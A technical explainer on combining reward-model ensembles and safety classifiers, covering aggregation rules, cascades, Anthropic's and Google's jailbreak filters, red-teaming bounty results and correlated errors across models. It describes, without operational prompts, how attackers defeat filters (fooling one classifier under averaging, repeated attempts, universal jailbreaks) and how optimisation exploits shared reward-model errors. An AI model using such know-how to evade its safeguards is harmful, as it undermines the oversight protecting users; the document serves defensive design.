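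The study's results also don't support its explanation, which is that cautious training makes the model's responses less varied and pushes them away from the reward models' training data. The three versions were almost equally varied before the second stage, and the most cautious one became slightly more varied during it. Its responses were also closer to the training data. The appendix derives that variety should increase with $\lambda$, but presents this as proof that it should decrease. So far, the study gives no reason to avoid a pessimistic reward. The members did disagree more about the cautious versions' responses, with a standard deviation that rose from 1.80 to 2.09, and this may deserve a follow-up with more settings and repeated runs.

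### Choosing the rule and the KL penalty

For best-of-n with up to about a hundred draws, the evidence favours using the mean score. A pessimistic rule becomes more attractive with thousands of draws, small reward models, noisy labels or long reinforcement learning runs. Coste and colleagues found that results improved noticeably when the ensemble grew from three members to four, but little from four to five, and that a wide range of variance coefficients worked. The best coefficient depends on the scale of the scores, so a developer should still try several.

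Comparing combination rules in best-of-n takes little computation, because once each ensemble member has scored a pool of responses, every rule and coefficient can rank the pool using those same scores. Human ratings are only worth collecting on prompts where the rules choose different responses, since the other prompts can't show which rule is better. The developer should then repeat the comparison on responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

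The KL penalty should stay even if the ensemble appears safe. Pessimism helps only when members disagree, whereas the KL penalty also limits errors that every member shares. Suppose all members overrate a response by 0.1 points. In a fully trained model, this error multiplies the response's probability relative to others by $e^{0.1/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty coefficient. That factor is 1.6 at $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty needed with a single reward model in Coste and colleagues' experiments, and 22,000 at $\lambda = 0.01$, which was enough for their ensembles. Training usually stops well before that point, but lowering the penalty twentyfold still removes much of the protection against shared errors.

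### Deciding when to stop

Coste and colleagues' advice that ensembles make early stopping unnecessary is only as reliable as their gold model. A developer whose model will serve real users needs to check it at regular intervals during training, either by having people compare new responses with the starting model's or by running unit tests. With 400 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate is 2.5 percentage points, small enough to tell 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence. If the developer uses these checks to pick the best of many checkpoints, the winner's measured win rate will be too high, for the same reason that the best of ten noisy scores is, so the developer should measure it again with a fresh set of comparisons.

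Loss on held-out preference pairs is a poor basis for choosing a model. In the PEPO experiments, stopping ordinary DPO at its lowest held-out loss gave a worse model than training for longer. Coste and colleagues found that optimising against the reward model with the highest held-out loss did not lead to overoptimisation, while optimising against others with lower losses did.

A KL limit copied from another paper is also unreliable, because papers estimate KL in different ways. Coste and colleagues use half the average squared logarithm of the probability ratio. With that formula applied to whole responses, an estimate of 150 means the true KL is at most $\sqrt{2 \times 150}$, or about 17 nats.

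### Signs of too much pessimism

Too much pessimism keeps the language model near answers on which the members already agree, and these are often generic. Responses may become bland, short or evasive, and the win rate against the starting model may stay near 50% even as the combined score rises. Dai and colleagues similarly criticize ensembles and KL penalties for also changing the scores of ordinary responses that the reward model could have judged accurately, which can steer training away from the best of them.

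Answers may be short because the rule is too cautious or because the members share a bias toward short answers. Eisenstein and colleagues' news summaries got shorter even under the plain mean because of such a shared bias. To tell the two causes apart, the developer can rank the same responses with the mean and with the pessimistic rule. If only the pessimistic rule ranks short answers higher, the members' scores diverge on longer ones, and a smaller coefficient should help. If both do, the bias is shared, and changing the coefficient will do little.

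It also helps to count how often each member gives the lowest score. Five members of similar quality on the same scale should each be lowest for about 20% of responses. If one member is lowest for 60%, it largely determines the combined score. Its scale may be wrong, or it may give low scores to some common kind of response. Raters can determine which by judging a sample of responses that this member scored low and the other four scored high.

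## Combining safety classifiers

Developers use a reward model's scores to rank responses, but a safety classifier's score has to end in a decision to block or allow. Let classifier $i$ give a text the harm score $h_i$ and flag it if $h_i$ exceeds the threshold $t_i$. Then $t_i - h_i$ is a safety score, which is negative when the classifier flags the text, and

$$\min_i\,(t_i - h_i) < 0 \iff h_i > t_i \text{ for at least one } i$$

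Blocking anything that at least one classifier flags is the same as applying the minimum rule to their safety scores. Only the sign of each score matters, so the classifiers don't need a common scale.

If one classifier covers biological weapons and another covers hacking, this any-flag rule is also the fuzzy "and" from earlier, since a text is safe only if it is safe in both respects. Averaging would be a mistake here, because a low hacking score could offset a high biological weapons score. When the classifiers all estimate the same harm, majority voting and averaging are serious alternatives.

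### False alarms and misses

Suppose five classifiers each flag 1% of harmless inputs and err independently. A harmless input gets past all five with probability $0.99^5 = 0.951$, so the any-flag rule blocks 4.9% of harmless traffic. To hold the total at $A$ with $m$ classifiers, each one may flag only

$$a = 1 - (1-A)^{1/m}$$

which is about 0.2% for a total of 1%. If the classifiers tend to flag the same harmless inputs, the total is lower than 4.9%, and it can never exceed 5%.

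Even a 1% false positive rate is high for a filter that checks all traffic. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, the filter blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one it could catch.

More classifiers reduce misses. If each one misses 10% of harmful inputs independently, all five miss only $0.1^5$, or 0.001%. But suppose that 2% of harmful inputs fool all five, while each classifier still misses 10% overall. Each then misses 8.2% of the remaining inputs, and the total is

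$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.082^5 \approx 2.0004\%$$

This is 2,000 times the estimate under independence. More classifiers with the same blind spot could remove the 0.0004% but not the 2%.

The two calculations also interact, because a classifier that may flag only 0.2% of harmless inputs needs a higher threshold and so misses more harmful ones. The size of the increase depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose that harmless and harmful inputs each have normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation. A false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10% then put the two averages 3.6 standard deviations apart. Cutting false alarms to 0.2% raises each classifier's miss rate from 10% to 23%, and all five together miss 0.07% of harmful inputs instead of 0.001%. This removes much of the gain, but the combined miss rate is still about 150 times lower than that of a single classifier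 with the same overall false-alarm rate of 1%.

The table applies the same assumptions, including independent errors, to other rules. The last column shows the results when the thresholds are adjusted so that every rule blocks 1% of harmless inputs.

| Rule | Harmless blocked | Harmful missed | Harmful missed at 1% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of five flags | 4.9% | 0.001% | 0.07% |
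| At least three flag | 0.001% | 0.9% | 0.0008% |
| All five flag | almost none | 41% | 0.2% |
| Average score is above the threshold | 0.00001% | 0.2% | below 0.000001% |

At the same false-alarm rate, the any-flag rule misses more harmful inputs than majority voting and far more than averaging. Five moderately high scores are strong evidence of harm when the classifiers' errors are independent, but the any-flag rule doesn't flag the input unless at least one score crosses the threshold. Averaging loses most of its advantage when the classifiers share errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two classifiers' scores, averaging misses 1.0% of harmful inputs and the any-flag rule misses 2.9%.

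When someone chooses inputs to fool the classifiers, averaging the scores can let a harmful input through even if only one classifier is fooled. Suppose four classifiers score an input 1 point above the blocking threshold, and a fifth, badly fooled, scores it 5 points below. The average is 0.2 points below the threshold, so the input passes. Both a majority vote and the any-flag rule would block it. The majority vote fails if at least three of the five classifiers miss the input, while the any-flag rule fails only if all five do.

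Around 2019 and 2020, image-recognition researchers tried to train ensembles whose members did not share such weaknesses. Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi trained the members' gradients to point in different directions, much as EDAC later did with critics. DVERGE, a method from Huanrui Yang and colleagues, trained each member to resist inputs that exploited the others. These ensembles were harder to fool with images designed for a different model. But in 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues tested 13 published defences with attacks designed specifically for them, and an ensemble trained for diversity was among those that failed.

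### Letting a cheap classifier decide what a stronger one checks

Running five large classifiers on every request takes a lot of compute. In a cascade, a small classifier screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious cases to a stronger classifier. In the simplest version, the system blocks a text only if both flag it. This is the opposite of the any-flag rule, because the combined safety score is now the maximum of the two scores.

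With the classifiers from the example, a two-stage cascade would block 0.01% of harmless inputs but miss 19% of harmful ones, so it needs lower thresholds. If the thresholds are lowered until each stage flags 10% of harmless inputs, each stage misses 1% of harmful ones under the same assumptions. The cascade then blocks 1% of harmless inputs and misses 2.0% of harmful ones. Two classifiers under the any-flag rule, with thresholds set to block the same 1% of harmless inputs, would miss 2.3% of harmful ones.

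The two opposite rules thus perform almost equally well here, but the cascade is cheaper. If the cheap classifier costs $c_1$ per request, the stronger one costs $c_2$, and a fraction $e$ of requests go to the second stage, the average cost is $c_1 + e\,c_2$. However, in a cascade the stronger classifier can't correct the cheap one's misses, because it never receives those inputs.

### Anthropic's input and output classifiers

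*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built mainly to stop its models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the response as the model writes it. Either can block the exchange, and the second can do so at any point in the response. Both are language models trained on synthetic examples, which another language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

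Anthropic paid outsiders to attack a prototype, a practice known as red-teaming. The 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a domain. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for any commercial product.

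Sharma and colleagues used a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer added. The model with only its ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 14% of them. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so the output classifier stopped three quarters of the remaining attacks. The 14% rate is low for an unfiltered model, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the classifiers.

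For a later version, Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of the two thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping the whole system within set limits on false alarms. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Measuring the combined false-alarm rate directly is better than dividing a total limit among the classifiers, because it doesn't require assuming that the classifiers are independent.

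On automated tests, this version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points (about 19 conversations), which was not statistically significant. The rise was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a system of this kind for a week. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post that shares the paper's title, reports that 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions and together spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

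### Combining probes with external classifiers

The successor system replaces the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier that checks the response in the context of the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that some exchanges look harmless unless the classifier has both the prompt and the response. Two classifiers that each receive only one of these can both miss the harm, and then the any-flag rule misses it too. Participants found serious weaknesses in the new system about half as often per attempt, but the classifier took 50% more compute to run.

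A cascade reduced the amount of computing needed. The first stage used about a third as much computing as the second and passed on roughly 10% of the traffic. By these figures, the two-stage system needs 0.43 times as much computing as running the stronger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the first stage can tolerate more false alarms because a flag leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

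The final system replaces the first stage with a probe, a small classifier whose input is the guarded model's activations, the numbers the model already computes while processing text. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for an external classifier with 4 billion parameters.

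The probe also adds variety. Cunningham and colleagues scored about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges with the probe and two external classifiers. The probe and the stronger external classifier agreed less on how to rank the exchanges than the two external classifiers did, although all three were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe with the stronger external classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two external classifiers, and used less compute. This fits the earlier finding that members pretrained separately correct more of one another's errors, though here the classifiers differ in their input. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

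In production, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an external classifier. The system then decides by a weighted average of the two scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The second stage of Anthropic's newer system uses a weighted average of the two scores, rather than the minimum or a plain "both must flag" rule. A very low score from one component can therefore cancel a high score from the other. With a blocking threshold of zero, for example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, and the exchange passes. The comparisons cover only weighted averages, so they don't show how the any-flag rule would have done with the same components.

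The table gives the results for each stage of development. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtains answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Cost is relative to that of the separate input and output classifiers.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming attempts | Production traffic refused |
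|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The extra computing clearly fell by a large amount, to about 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4 in the final system, according to Anthropic. The improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the original paper to 0.05%. The drop is about a third when measured from the 0.073% in the table, and the two-stage cascade refused less often than the final system does.

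The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. If the final system were as vulnerable per attempt as the two-stage cascade, we would expect 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the chance of finding at most one would be 48%. Even at the rate of the original pair of classifiers, that chance would be 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but attempts by the same person aren't, so the real uncertainty is greater. Anthropic also changed the bounties and half of the questions between the rounds.

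Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Google's cascade with two thresholds

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, studied a cascade for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has deployed. A probe gives each prompt a score $p$, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

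$$\text{decision} = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } p \le \tau_1 \\ \text{ask a language model} & \text{if } \tau_1 < p < \tau_2 \\ \text{block} & \text{if } p \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

This formula includes both opposite rules as special cases. If $\tau_2$ is so high that the probe never blocks anything by itself, the system blocks only what both the probe and the language model flag. If $\tau_1$ is so low that the probe never allows anything by itself, the system blocks whatever either of them flags. Between these extremes, the system relies on the probe alone when its score is very high or very low and runs the language model only on the rest.

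Kramár and colleagues compared the options by an error rate that weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an error of 2.04% by itself, and the probe had 2.64%. A cascade that sent about 8% of prompts to Flash had a lower error than either. Another cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of running Flash on everything. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

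Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse, because beyond the best setting Flash was replacing probe decisions that were more reliable than its own. Sending every case to the larger model is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice.

The classifiers also miss many attacks despite the low weighted error. Flash missed 21% of the harmful requests that another language model had rewritten to disguise them, and the probe missed 42%. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

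OpenAI also uses a cascade. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk topic such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content only if it does.

### When a person does the searching

A person attacking a filter can submit any text and keep trying, whereas a KL penalty can keep a language model near its starting point during training. With enough attempts, even a small miss rate makes a success likely. At a miss rate of 0.07%, 1,000 independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success. If 2% of harmful inputs fool every classifier, 35 attempts give about the same chance. A universal jailbreak is worse because the person can reuse it for the next question.

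Each refusal also shows an attacker which side of the threshold the text fell on, which can help them improve later attempts. Developers can reduce this feedback, but honest users want to know why a request failed. Anthropic at first gave Claude Fable 5 some safeguards that users couldn't see, then apologised and made them visible. The company said, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that visible safeguards are easier to work around and that keeping them robust would mean more false positives.

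Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows the same trade-off. Because the model is better at hacking than its predecessors, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless requests. The classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch but are more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. When Anthropic released the model in September 2026, it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also offers the model to vetted users with looser safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.1, so it no longer needs a single threshold that suits everyone.

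McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* that a determined attacker could still defeat layered filters.

A fixed test leaves out some of the developer's advantages. In its public demonstration, Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged for the whole week and let participants use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough. A real attacker would have to find that out by following the answer's instructions. Anthropic could also investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifiers, and update the classifiers when it discovers a weakness.

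Counting flags per account is effective because each failed attempt to get past the classifiers adds a flag. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, a harmless user who sends 100 requests has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of triggering three or more flags, if the false alarms are independent. In practice they cluster, and a chemistry teacher may trigger several in one afternoon. It is therefore better to have a person review an account with repeated flags than to close it automatically.

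These calculations also assume that the classifiers are running and that the system acts on their flags. During the first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the response. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports a larger gap, which lasted 11 months. Such a fault disables every classifier that depends on the faulty component at once, however different their errors are. Cunningham and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system end to end as well as each classifier.

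## Finding the mistakes that all members share

A mistake that every scorer has learned is harder to find than a software fault that disables every classifier. Testing the whole system reveals the fault immediately, but comparing the scorers doesn't reveal the mistake, because they agree on it. Developers can estimate how much of an ensemble's error is shared only by using evidence from outside the ensemble.

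### The effective number of members

Suppose the members' scores are on a common scale, and write member $j$'s score for a response $y$ as

$$s_j(y) = q(y) + c(y) + u_j(y)$$

Here $q$ is the true quality, $c$ the shared error and $u_j$ the individual error of member $j$. Both kinds of error average zero over the responses to a prompt, and the individual errors are independent of one another and of the shared error. If the shared error has variance $\sigma_c^2$ and each individual error has variance $\sigma_u^2$, then each member's total error has variance $\sigma^2 = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_u^2$, and the total errors of any two members have correlation $\rho = \sigma_c^2/\sigma^2$.

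Averaging $J$ members divides the variance of the individual part by $J$ and leaves the shared part as it was:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \sigma_c^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{J} = \sigma^2\,\frac{1+(J-1)\rho}{J}$$

With fully independent members, the variance would be $\sigma^2$ divided by their number. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance as the actual ensemble:

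$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

As $J$ grows, this approaches $1/\rho$ and never exceeds it. Nine members with a correlation of 0.44 count as $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.44)$, or about two, and a tenth member would add 0.02.

| Correlation | 5 members | 9 members | 100 members | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

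The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. It requires the correlation between the members' errors, not their scores. Two excellent scorers have highly correlated scores because both track quality, which is not a problem. Computing the errors requires the true quality, or at least an anchor that approximates it.

### Why disagreement misses the shared part

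Subtracting the mean score from a member's score cancels both the true quality and the shared error, leaving only the difference between that member's individual error and the average individual error. The expected variance among the members' scores is therefore

$$\frac{J-1}{J}\,\sigma_u^2$$

Disagreement among an ensemble's members doesn't reveal the error they share. Suppose two ensembles each have four members, and every member's error has a variance of 1. In the first ensemble, the correlation between members' errors is 0.9, so the variance among the scores is 0.075 on average and the variance of the mean's error is 0.925. In the second, the correlation is 0.1, and the figures are 0.675 and 0.325. The variance among the scores is nine times as large in the second ensemble, but its mean is much more accurate.

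*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August 2026, proves that no other calculation on the scores can recover the shared error either. The proof takes two lines. Choose any function $h(y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, and define

$$q'(y) = q(y) + h(y), \qquad c'(y) = c(y) - h(y)$$

Then $q' + c' + u_j = q + c + u_j = s_j$ for every member. The two descriptions produce the same scores, and so the same mean, minimum and variance, although they differ in true quality and shared error.

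For example, suppose every member scores confident answers one point higher than hesitant ones. Confident answers may really be one point better, or every member may be overrating answers that are no better. The scores are the same in both cases, and adding members doesn't change that. A developer can tell the two cases apart only with an anchor or an assumption about what the shared error looks like. CARE, a method that tries to remove influences common to several judges, relies on such assumptions.

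### How much error a search can reach

Let $z(y)$ be the error of the mean score, which consists of the shared error plus the average individual error. Suppose that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $v$. The argument that earlier limited the expected maximum of $N$ normal values to $\sqrt{2\log N}$ then gives, for a search over $K$ candidate responses,

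$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k \le K} z(y_k)\Big] \le \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

The score of the selected response can't overstate its quality by more than the largest error among the candidates, so the same limit applies to the average overstatement.

A limit on the lost quality follows from the selection itself. Let $\hat y$ be the selected response and $y^*$ the best of the candidates. Because $\hat y$ has at least as high a score,

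$$q(\hat y) + z(\hat y) \ge q(y^*) + z(y^*), \quad\text{so}\quad q(y^*) - q(\hat y) \le z(\hat y) - z(y^*)$$

The right-hand side is at most the largest error minus the smallest, which averages no more than $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$.

For normal errors, $v = \sigma^2/J_{\text{eff}}$, so both limits depend on $\log K$ divided by the effective number of members. An ensemble with two effective members therefore has the same limits for $K^2$ candidates as a single scorer has for $K$. With $\sigma = 1$, the overstatement limit for one scorer and 100 candidates is 3.03. The nine members with a correlation of 0.44 reach that limit at about 10,000 candidates. Even infinitely many members with this correlation would reach it at about 35,000.

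The theorem covers the mean and any other weighted average whose weights are fixed in advance, but not the minimum, which puts all its weight on whichever member scores a given response lowest. The limit on overstatement still applies to the minimum, because the minimum is never higher than the mean. The limit on lost quality doesn't, because one member can underrate the best response by far more than the mean does.

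The assumption about the tails also matters, because the occasional huge errors in the earlier comparison of the mean and the minimum would violate it. Reinforcement learning causes a further problem by moving the language model towards responses that the scorers overrate, where the errors no longer average zero. The preprint extends the theorem to searches that react to earlier scores, but only if the errors average zero throughout.

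### Tests on small reward models

The preprint estimated the effective number of members for an ensemble of four reward models, two built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, using a reward model based on Llama as the anchor. The estimate was about 1.5 for responses from each of two small language models. With best-of-32, using four members instead of one reduced the overstatement of the selected response's quality by 33% to 46%, but reduced the quality lost relative to the best candidate by only 10% to 16%. These figures depend on the anchor. Any error in the anchor looks like an error shared by all four members, so the true effective number may be somewhat higher than 1.5.

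A second test used grade-school mathematics problems, where responses can be checked reliably against the correct answer. A 360-million-parameter language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them.

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single member | 9 |
| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation | 13 |
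| Weights chosen to minimise the error variance | 13 |

None of the other rules was distinguishable from the mean. The minimum selected one more correct answer than the mean, but the confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.7 percentage points worse to 4.2 points better, which is too wide to show that the rules are equally good. The benefit of using five members instead of one was clearer: it raised the share of problems with a correct selection by 2.8 percentage points, averaged over the possible choices of the single member, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

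Of the 120 problems, 44 had at least one correct answer among the 32, but every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of those 44. The test covers one task and a very weak language model that gets about 3% of its answers right, so it is weak evidence of how the rules would compare on larger models.

The preprint also proposes a certificate, an upper limit on the selected response's error that a developer can compute from test data and that holds with a chosen probability. In all 855 settings tested, the limit was too loose to use, because it was no lower than the largest error the scale allowed. With 80 pairs of test answers, the allowance for uncertainty in the variance estimate was about 0.61, while the estimate itself was typically 0.017. A useful limit would have required roughly 100,000 pairs.

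### Similar mistakes from different companies

Choosing members from different companies would be a simple remedy if their models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and one from Stanford's Helm project (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, which mostly have ten options, the rates were 42% and 13%.

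Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, but accuracy made a larger difference. In a regression on the Helm data, sharing a developer added about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, while both models being one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between them.

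Part of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, accurate models will all choose the correct option and be marked wrong. But this can't explain the results on a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The models' departures from human ratings were strongly correlated there too, and more so for accurate models.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) studied the same question with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. In one part of the study, Google's Gemma 2 27B judged about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Kim and colleagues report that the study found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that judges favour models similar to themselves. In their own work, Kim and colleagues found that using one model's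 answers as the key for grading others overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked the mistakes they shared with that model as correct.

Judging responses is closer to what reward models do. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families choose the better of two responses on 1,000 items from the RewardBench benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.44, so the nine were equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. A majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge.

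Kohli also used three sets of 1,000 items that ask, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, each with labels from 100 people. The effective number of judges was between 2.2 and 2.5. On one set, MNLI, the correlation was 0.39, which caps the effective number at 2.6. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Independent judges of the same quality would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

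Using judges from different model families gave little protection against shared errors. On MNLI, errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same family than between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined two families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

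More sophisticated voting didn't help much either. Kohli calculated how accurate each panel would have been if its judges' errors were independent. Stable methods of weighting the judges closed at most 11% of the gap between that and the panel's actual accuracy. One method that used the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on another dataset. Some of the judges, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect more accurate models to err more independently.

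### The chance that every member fails

The average correlation between pairs of members doesn't determine how often all members fail together. Suppose each of three scorers fails on half of the test cases, and any two fail together on a quarter. Every pairwise correlation is then zero. If the scorers are fully independent, all three fail together on an eighth of the cases. If the third scorer fails exactly when only one of the other two fails, the three never all fail together. If it fails exactly when the other two both fail or both succeed, all three fail together on a quarter of the cases.

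Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this ambiguity to explain why correlations can make a large group of models look safer than it is. Suppose a fraction $\pi$ of cases defeats every member, and on all other cases each member fails independently with probability $\alpha$. The chance that all $m$ members fail is

$$\pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

which falls towards $\pi$ as members join and never goes below it. The earlier safety classifiers, which each miss 10% of harmful inputs and share a 2% blind spot, fit this description. The correlation between their misses is only 0.18, so five of them count as nearly three, a respectable number that gives no hint of the blind spot.

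Chen looked for this pattern in the answers of 67 models from 21 providers to 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%, and a more detailed version that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. The prediction was exact for groups of two models and fell further short as the group grew, as expected from the formula. All 18 models tested on 63 programming problems failed the same five, about three times the predicted number.

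The evidence comes from few events, so a handful of wrong answer keys or grading errors among the 17 problems could explain much of the excess. The models were also answering questions rather than rating answers, so the numbers don't apply directly to reward models.

Models shared more failures when they had to write their own answers than when they chose from options. On 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the options from 79 such questions, all the models failed on the same 10. Part of this difference arises because at least one model in a large group will usually guess the right option. Reward model tests with only two responses per item have the same weakness, since nine members guessing at random would all choose the worse response on only about one item in 512. A developer should therefore use freely written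 responses to estimate the rate of shared failure, counting the cases where every member is wrong.

### An audit for shared mistakes

The audit should begin with an anchor, because every later step depends on it. Correct answers and unit tests are the best anchors for mathematics and code. Open-ended writing usually requires human ratings, preferably from experts with time to check facts. If the same hurried raters supply both the training preferences and the anchor ratings, they may favour the same confidently stated mistakes in both.

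Another reward model is a poor anchor for finding mistakes that all members share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* used two reward models from different families as anchors for the same responses. Their rankings correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite responses.

Even an unbiased anchor contains noise, and noise inflates the estimate of shared error. If the anchor is $q + \eta$, subtracting it from the members' scores puts $-\eta$ into every member's apparent error. A second anchor with independent noise removes the problem. Let $\bar s$ be the mean score, and let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the two anchors, all measured relative to their averages for the prompt. Then

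$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar s - a_1)(\bar s - a_2)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

because the two noises are unrelated to each other and to the members' errors, and their products average zero. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate from one anchor rose to 1.63 as its noise increased, while the estimate from two stayed at 0.62. Two separate groups of raters could serve as the two anchors, provided that they don't share a bias.

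Next, the developer should take good responses and make a copy of each with one defect, such as a wrong figure, an invented citation, a missing safety warning or three paragraphs of padding. The defects should also include the weaknesses that Bukharin and colleagues found, such as gibberish in the middle of a long text. The original is better by construction, so no one has to rate the pairs. If every member scores the flawed copy at least as high as the original, the developer has found a shared mistake.

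The developer should also check the combined score, because it may not fall even when one member's score does. Suppose a wrong figure lowers one member's score from 3.0 to 2.5, while another member's score rises from 2.0 to 2.1. The minimum then rises to 2.1, and the flawed copy scores higher than the original. The developer should also test harmless changes, such as a different layout, to find out whether they affect the members' scores.

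If none of $n$ independent copies fools every member, the true rate at which that kind of flaw fools them all could still be as high as about $3/n$ (95% confidence), or 1% after 300 copies. Planted flaws reveal only mistakes that someone thought of, so the audit also has to include responses that optimisation produced.

Before optimising, the developer should set aside a scorer with different pretraining and preference data from the members, and keep it out of both the ensemble and tuning. Kohli's results show that picking a scorer from a different company isn't enough, so it is worth measuring how strongly its errors correlate with the members' errors on the anchored responses. This scorer can rate every response, which human raters can't do. If its scores fall while the combined score rises, people should look at those responses. If its scores rise too, it may share the members' mistake.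 Once the developer uses its scores to choose models, the search exploits it too, so the developer should replace it.

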